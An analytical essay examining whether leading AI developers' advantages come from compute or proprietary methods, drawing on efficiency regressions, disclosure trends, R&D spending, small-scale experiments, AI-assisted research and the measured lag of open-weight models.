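$$M = 10^{\,\text{effect}/\beta_c}$$

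For the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, the effect is 0.692, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The middle of the first period and the middle of the last are roughly 1.6 years apart, so this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to several estimates from other methods. Oddly, the effect for the middle period is slightly higher, at 0.702, which implies that all the shared progress in this regression had occurred by mid-2024.

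The same conversion gives these factors for the ten major developers, relative to small ones. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, with β_c held at 0.789:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9–57 |
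| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The study's efficiency estimates are least precise for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most to this question. OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient, and the estimates for the other two are no more precise. The study therefore can't show whether any of the three has methods that others lack.

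The developers at the top of the table weren't leading the frontier, and their advantage wasn't very secret. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style material written by larger models. Nvidia made some of its small models by cutting down bigger ones. Both companies described their methods in papers, though Microsoft didn't release its synthetic data. Mertens and colleagues define secret sauce broadly enough to include good datasets and teacher models, so a high factor doesn't necessarily mean a company has an algorithm others lack. Training a model to do well on exam questions like those in MMLU-Pro would also raise the factor.

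Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for who made each model and when. With equal compute, the more efficient model might score 60% and the other 30%. On a test of competition mathematics, the gap is 186-fold. Errors in the compute figures and specialisation must account for some of this variation, but if a company had a reliable secret method, its models would probably be more alike. Across all 809 models, the developer explains 14% of the variation in scores, compute explains 32%, and 47% is specific to individual models.

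### The best models and the small ones

Mertens and colleagues reach their main conclusion by comparing particular pairs of models. One pair is the best model of the first period and the best of the last. The other is an early model that passed 15% on MMLU-Pro and the smallest later one from a major developer to do so. The lower rows show how much each part of the regression contributed to the change in log-odds:

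| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) | Google's Flan UL2 (16.6%) |
| Later model | GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| Change in compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

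At the frontier, compute alone would have improved models by more than they actually improved. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise the share as 80–90%. Below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, or almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. The developers' own methods contributed about as much to the 50-fold fall as shared progress did. The researchers conclude that no company is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute, and that proprietary methods mostly help companies build small, efficient models.

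This would strongly support the compute view if the figures for the best models were reliable. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The researchers took parameter and token counts for it and 15 other models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates, and those counts imply 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Llama 3 405B. The regression produces the −1.3 because GPT-4.5 didn't do better with so much compute, and that figure amounts to a 44-fold loss of efficiency. GPT-4.5 may have been that inefficient, but the compute estimate may also be too high. If it is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the 2.5.

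The researchers also repeated the analysis without those 16 models and say that it confirms their findings. I doubt this is much comfort.

The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, which the paper lists at 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula 6ND gives that figure if N counts all 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1, which was built on V3, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 16 times less. With that figure, compute contributes about 0.5 to the improvement over Llama 2 70B instead of 1.5. The two scores imply a total improvement of 1.8, so compute would explain less than a third of it. (The published table gives a total of 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2, so it also contains another error.) This correction is crude, because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β_c. Recounting would probably also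 raise DeepSeek's own factor well above 2.3.

The results also change with the choice of models. With only major developers' models included, shared progress is equivalent to just 2.2 times the compute, and the margin of error includes no progress. The estimate is 1.7 times for the smaller half of these models and 51 times for the larger half. In the larger half, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47, so the 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

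The 50-fold fall in compute for small models appears to leave out the compute used to train a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. The study's compute figure matches the retraining alone. Training the larger model had taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times as much as Flan UL2, so a newcomer without such a model couldn't have made Minitron 4B with a fiftieth of Flan UL2's compute.

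The researchers excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. One of the ten was o1, the clearest recent case of a leader having a method that others lacked. They report that progress at the frontier depends less on scale when the ten are included. The regression is also worse at detecting temporary advantages than permanent ones, because it gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, and advantages from secret methods are more likely to be temporary. If a company finds something valuable and its rivals copy it six months later, most of the benefit ends up in the residuals or in shared progress.

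### What Google DeepMind holds back

Companies' publishing rules give some idea of how long they expect a secret to last. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

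A six-month lead in every method would be equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much compute at Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, or 3.2 times as much at Ho's rate of 10-fold a year. That would help, but it falls well short of offsetting a tenfold difference in compute. Google presumably also thinks that a method loses much of its value within six months, or it would wait longer to publish. It may be right. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on.

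DeepMind has also blocked some papers entirely rather than just delaying them, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Those could be the most valuable papers, and nobody outside knows how long their contents will stay private. Other withheld work had little to do with better methods. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind also held back results that made Google's models look weak, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but that number doesn't show whether they include the important ones.

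### Shorter and later model reports

Developers now also disclose less about the models they release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build, release and monitor their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6 and Anthropic 5. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

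The average exaggerates the change, partly because the researchers scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they also made several indicators stricter. But some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

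A company's silence about its methods is weak evidence that it has a valuable secret. Meta described Llama 3 in great detail but published far less about Llama 4, a model that disappointed people. A company may also keep quiet about its data for legal reasons, since a published list of sources would make copyright lawsuits easier to bring. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit over books. Many of the indicators concern energy use or rules for users, and disclosing those wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

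When developers disclose less, any lead they have in methods probably lasts longer, because followers have to find by experiment what they could once have read. Less disclosure also makes it harder to study whether such a lead exists. Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside website's estimates of OpenAI's training compute because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures.

### What Anthropic pays its staff

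If a method is mostly unwritten, a company can keep it by retaining the people who developed it. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in one quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is about $108,000 per person per month, though the total is only about a sixth of the company's recent quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure.

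The stock gives employees a reason to stay. They earn most of the restricted stock over four years, so anyone who leaves early gives some of it up. Anthropic has yet to record $26.8 billion in expenses for awards it has already made, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about $5 million per employee. The incentive is weaker for those who joined first. By June 2026, employees could already exercise about half of the $98 billion in stock options, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

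These figures are averages over all employees, including sales staff and lawyers, and they depend heavily on a share price that has risen very quickly. Even figures for individual researchers wouldn't show whether a company was paying for secrets or for ability. Junior researchers' pay is more informative, because they have few secrets to bring with them. OpenAI and Anthropic still pay them about twice as much as DeepSeek does after Epoch AI adjusts for the lower cost of living in China. The companies must be paying that premium mostly for ability, or for the ability they hope these researchers have.

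Anthropic's growth also makes secrets harder to keep. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its current staff joined less than two years ago. Many people now know at least part of how the company builds its models, and some of them will eventually work elsewhere.

### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company can also sue when departing employees take its secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that employees who left xAI for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code related to the chatbot Grok. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that xAI had sued one former employee a month earlier. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint.

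She dismissed the amended version on 15 June, this time permanently. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports her ruling that xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information.

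The court never ruled on whether xAI's information was valuable. xAI's decision to sue suggests it thought so, though Musk had also been fighting OpenAI in court over other matters. The case is better evidence of how little the law does to keep methods private. California generally doesn't let employers stop people from joining a competitor, so a company has to connect particular information to the new employer, and an engineer who remembers what worked leaves no copied files behind. A rival also may not need to hire anyone. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including AI developers training on its models' answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

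xAI's case took nine months, longer than DeepMind's embargo. Even if xAI had won, much of what its engineers knew in the summer of 2025 would probably have been out of date by then.

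## How much compute it takes to invent a new method

A newcomer who can't get a leader's methods could try to invent better ones. Sutskever thinks this takes little hardware, and gives the Transformer as one example. Barnett, who works at MIRI, collected evidence on how typical that example is. He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping the compute researchers may use, so he estimated how much was used to develop each of the 36 pretraining methods in his catalogue.

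### The experiments behind 36 methods

For each method, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations, and added up the results. Some figures came from the papers' authors. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips used, because some methods take few operations to develop but many chips. For example, a new way of dividing a model among chips gives mathematically the same result as the old way, so researchers can check it without training a full model. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations, most of them for this reason.

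The table gives some examples from both ends of the catalogue. The costs are what the same operations would cost today at $2 an hour for an H100, a typical price according to Epoch AI, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed:

| Method | Year | FLOP | Cost today | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | $13 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $56 | 0.09 |
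| FlashAttention (computes attention faster) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $870 | 2.6 |
| PTD-P (divides a model among chips in three ways at once) | 2021 | negligible | – | 485 |
| Chinchilla's scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $150,000 | not known |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | $220,000 | not known |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | $540,000 | not known |

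The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight GPUs, and a single H100 could now repeat all their published experiments in a little over a day. Developing multi-token prediction took almost 10,000 times as much compute, the most of any method in the catalogue, but that much compute costs only about half a million dollars.

Barnett found that about half of the methods would have been possible under either of two strict limits: no more total compute than GPT-2's training took, or no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow the invention of methods much, and that American export controls probably don't slow it much in rival countries either.

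But the methods that meet the GPT-2 limit are mostly older. None of the eight methods from 2024 would have met it, and seven exceeded it by a factor of more than 30.

The hardware result is even weaker. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods, and the estimate that about half would have been possible on eight H100s excludes the other 13. Those 13 include nine of the eleven methods that took the most operations. Someone with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than a year and a half to repeat the experiments for multi-head latent attention, and almost four years for multi-token prediction.

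Among methods that took more than a negligible number of operations, the compute required to invent one grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware required grew 2.14-fold. Since a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, the cost of the experiments behind a new method roughly doubled annually. A team with a fixed dollar budget could afford about half as many such projects each year as the year before. But training compute for the largest models has been growing about 5-fold a year, so a developer whose compute grew at that rate, even at a tenth of the scale, could run about twice as many each year.

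If the trend continues to 2028, the typical method in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.4 million at today's prices. That would be too much for most university groups, but a company like MiniMax could easily afford it.

Barnett acknowledges that his totals leave out a lot. They cover published experiments, but not the failed ideas and early attempts that came before them, or most of the later work of confirming that a method holds up in large models. That confirmation can take more compute than the original paper. OpenAI's researchers used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to introduce fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, and DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to test it again for its own models. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the totals don't show the minimum an invention needed.

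### What developers spend on everything except the final run

Companies' accounts give a better idea of what the whole search costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
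|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Zhipu come from their stock-market filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs by converting each released model's training compute into dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and chips that usually ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining. MiniMax's share depends a good deal on its video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. Without them, the share falls to about 12%.

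OpenAI's figures are less reliable, because they come from press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. The conclusion probably still holds. GPT-4.5 was the largest run of the period, and even using Epoch AI's highest estimates for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

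The last column includes generating synthetic data and training unreleased models as well as testing new methods, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Even so, OpenAI had about 41 times as much as MiniMax to spend on looking for better methods.

These figures are compatible with Barnett's. MiniMax's $109 million would pay for about 200 sets of experiments as large as those behind multi-token prediction, and OpenAI's $4.5 billion for more than 8,000. So a poorer company can afford to invent a method, as DeepSeek did, but a richer one can try far more ideas and afford far more failures. If followers could simply copy what worked, they would probably need fewer experiments than the leader. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that, but Zhipu's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether followers need fewer experiments.

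### When small tests give the wrong answer

A developer with little compute has to test ideas in small models, and an idea that pays off only in large ones may look useless there. Suppose the standard method A and a new method B have these avoidable losses, with C measured in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP:

$$\ell_A = 2.0\,C^{-0.10}, \qquad \ell_B = 2.2\,C^{-0.12}$$

B starts out worse but improves faster:

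| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 10²² | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The curves cross at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A student who compares the two methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP will drop B, even though a company that tries B at 10²⁴ FLOP will find that A would need six times as much compute to match it.

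The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If B is the standard method and A is the new idea, A looks like a clear improvement at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a developer who adopts it for a large run gets a worse model than B would have produced.

Someone with little compute can do better by running several small tests and comparing the slopes. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, B's disadvantage shrinks from 10% to 5%, which suggests that B will eventually become the better method. But predicting when that will happen requires very precise measurements. If they measure the difference between the exponents as 0.01 when it is really 0.02, the predicted crossing moves from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

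Recent work on optimizers shows how hard it is to predict from small tests how well a method will work at larger scale. Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a speedup of about 1.4 times for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, if researchers correctly adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model grows. With the wrong adjustment, the speedup quickly disappears, so poor tuning may partly explain the shrinking advantage that Wen and colleagues saw. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) adds that rankings also change with the length of training, so a short test can mislead even if the model is the right size.

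Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They think small tests have a bad reputation mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using many combinations of settings, and checked the resulting scaling law on models with up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they used the best of 4 combinations at each size, a rough one with the best of 64, and an accurate one with the best of 256.

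Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who picks settings at random would need about 13 tries on average to find a good combination for the smallest model, but three or four for the larger one.

Thorough tuning is affordable at this scale. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs cost about $500 at most. The field had taken years to settle whether to normalise before or after each block of a Transformer. Lourie and colleagues used this approach and found that normalising before the block works better as models grow.

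However, that question already had a known answer, and their largest model was tiny. They warn that extrapolating losses to larger scales compounds small errors, and that research on data probably needs different techniques. Careful small experiments seem good enough to find promising methods, but somebody still has to pay for a larger run to test a method before using it in an expensive model.

### Muon and the NanoGPT speedrun

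The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, the same hardware as Barnett's limit. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $2 per GPU-hour, one attempt at the latest record costs about 40 cents.

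The third record introduced Muon, which Moonshot later used for Kimi K2 and Zhipu for GLM-4.5. So people with a single machine can still, at least occasionally, invent a method that large developers adopt.

Most of the progress came from less original work. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contributors imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Invention became more common once contributors had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records used an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR warns that tricks useful only in small models probably won't help at the frontier, and it took companies with much larger budgets to show that Muon also helps in large models.

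### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. If AI systems can do a growing part of it, a developer can use compute for research labor as well as experiments.

METR (2026) tested this on the speedrun in a second study, giving AI agents continuous access to four H100 servers and asking them to beat record 78. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, for each further 1% improvement. It then looked for the budget above which people are better value than agents. That budget was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which made no real progress. For the best agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, it was up to about $3,000, which implies an improvement of little more than 1%. Spending more than that on the agents brought little further improvement.

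Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup wasted some of that, and the agents predate GPT-6 Astra, so current systems may do better. Still, if labor gets cheap, experiments would probably become the larger part of the cost, which would put developers without many chips at a disadvantage.

The AI companies' own figures suggest much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, all self-reported:

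- Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

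These figures are hard to interpret. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI didn't give its starting share, but it must have been 1% or less, since no share can exceed 100%. There is less outside evidence, and it points to smaller effects. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

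Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, that happens if

$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

The 1 is the estimated return to research, meaning that efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. The 6.5 is how strongly capability, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, responds to better algorithms. The unknown ε is how much each additional point on the index raises research effort, and it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive while its models gained 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. The researchers stress that their calibration is very rough and that the effect of each point seems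 to be growing.

Richer developers could pull ahead without reaching that threshold. Suppose research effort depends equally on labor L and experimental compute E:

$$R = L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

If two companies employ the same number of good researchers but one has ten times the compute, its research effort is √10, or about 3.2, times the other's. If AI agents replace the researchers and both companies run them on their own chips, the company with more compute has ten times as much of both inputs. Its research effort is then 10 times the other's, because the other company no longer has human researchers to help make up for its lack of chips.

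The real advantage could be smaller or larger than in this example. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labor can replace experimental compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. If the two are poor substitutes, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for experiments to finish. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up work and combine the results. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures. A poorer developer can compete more easily in the first kind of work because it takes less compute to test.

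Epoch AI thinks frontier companies get a noticeable but modest advantage today from running more of the best AI systems on their own research. It expects this to matter much more within a few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

A company's research advantage depends heavily on whether rivals can use the same models. A company that keeps its best model private for about three months might have a system four points better than anything its competitors can buy. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, that lead would make its research about 40% more productive. If it sells the model immediately, competitors get equally good help but can still afford less of it.

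## How quickly followers catch up, and by what routes

The leading developers can afford far more experiments than their followers, yet the followers have stayed within months of them. Researchers usually measure this gap with open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them, and because most of the best ones now come from Chinese developers with much smaller budgets. The lag of open models is only a rough guide to how far poorer developers trail, because Amazon, a rich company, also releases open models, while Alibaba has kept its best ones closed.

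### Measuring the lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results and counted a closed model as matched if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

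That rule favors open models. If an open model has to score higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Their margins of error overlap so much that they probably count as equal under the looser rule. The six-month figure fits the gap in points better. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and at the recent rate of about 15 points a year, the frontier takes a little over six months to gain that much.

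Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months (September 2026) is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures the length by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla has the horizon of closed models doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and an open model that far behind it would have one of about 7. Mozilla also has the horizon of open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and a small error in either doubling time would change that date a lot.

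The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about how language models work. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

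Raschka's rule resembles Epoch AI's stricter one, so his 93-day lag is comparable to Epoch's six-month figure rather than its four-month one. The apparent halving of the lag during 2026 may reflect his use of a different index and of a single day soon after a major open release. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next release. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

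The measured lag can depend a lot on the day chosen. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3 405B was just 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. But open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* The day before Llama 3 405B came out, the lag would have looked several times as long.

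The lag also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released by Zhipu in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the same model was 3.4 months behind on the more general Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

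AISI had found that open models from the first nine months of 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months on hacking, so open models had gained ground by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, in October. The tests differ, so the gap may not have widened again.

### Where public scores understate the gap

All of these measures compare models that outsiders can test, but leaders sometimes have better models they haven't released. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a follower four months behind the best public models is seven months behind that company. Epoch AI and Raschka both mention this problem, but neither can correct for it.

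Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, plausibly because developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public ones. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index, but Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think this has changed, and that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

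On some tasks, closed models lead by much more than the averages suggest. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 beat Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work such as reports and analyses, which means winning about 63% of comparisons. When models had to find several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Epoch AI reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

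Some errors may make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so they may be slightly better than its results suggest. Kimi K3 also ranked first in a contest for building website interfaces as soon as it entered. The 2026 evidence seems to show a lag of four to seven months in general ability, and a somewhat longer one behind the leaders' unreleased models.

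### Does a route help followers more than leaders?

Epoch AI's Anson Ho, in the analysis behind the compute view's main estimate, asks how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay this close. They can invent methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho judges each route by how much more it helps followers than leaders, because gains that everybody shares leave the tenfold gap unchanged.

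Of these routes, only invention could put a follower ahead. Ho doubts that it favors followers, partly because experiments need compute and rich companies pay more. He adds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. For this route to help, poorer companies would have to invent much faster than OpenAI or Google, and he thinks the opposite is more likely.

### Copying a method

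Followers were slow to catch up at first. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Meta did not release OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it judged roughly comparable, until May 2022, and it gave the weights only to researchers who applied. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta caught up sixteen months later with Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that estimate, Meta used almost twice as much compute as OpenAI.

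Reasoning models spread much faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho's figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which would mean R1 took a tenth of the compute. He calls his o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little.

OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about o1, so openness can't explain why o1 was copied faster. A more likely reason is that copying GPT-3 required a larger pretraining run than almost anyone had attempted, while a developer in 2024 could add reasoning training to a model it already had. Far more companies also had the chips and staff by then. Ho suggests that a breakthrough speeds up copying because rivals put serious effort into something once they know it is possible.

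His other case is RoseTTAFold, an academic team's answer to DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. The team finished it within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. They knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture, the loss function or the training tricks. DeepMind published those details on the same day as the team's paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

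Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, but the comparison depends on how the team used its chips. His total matches 64 Nvidia V100s running for four weeks at 30% of their peak ordinary 16-bit speed. The V100 also has special circuits for matrix arithmetic that are about four times as fast. If the team also ran those circuits at 30% of their peak, RoseTTAFold took about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold is still a good example of how much a team can work out from an outline, but it is weak evidence that a follower can copy a model with less compute.

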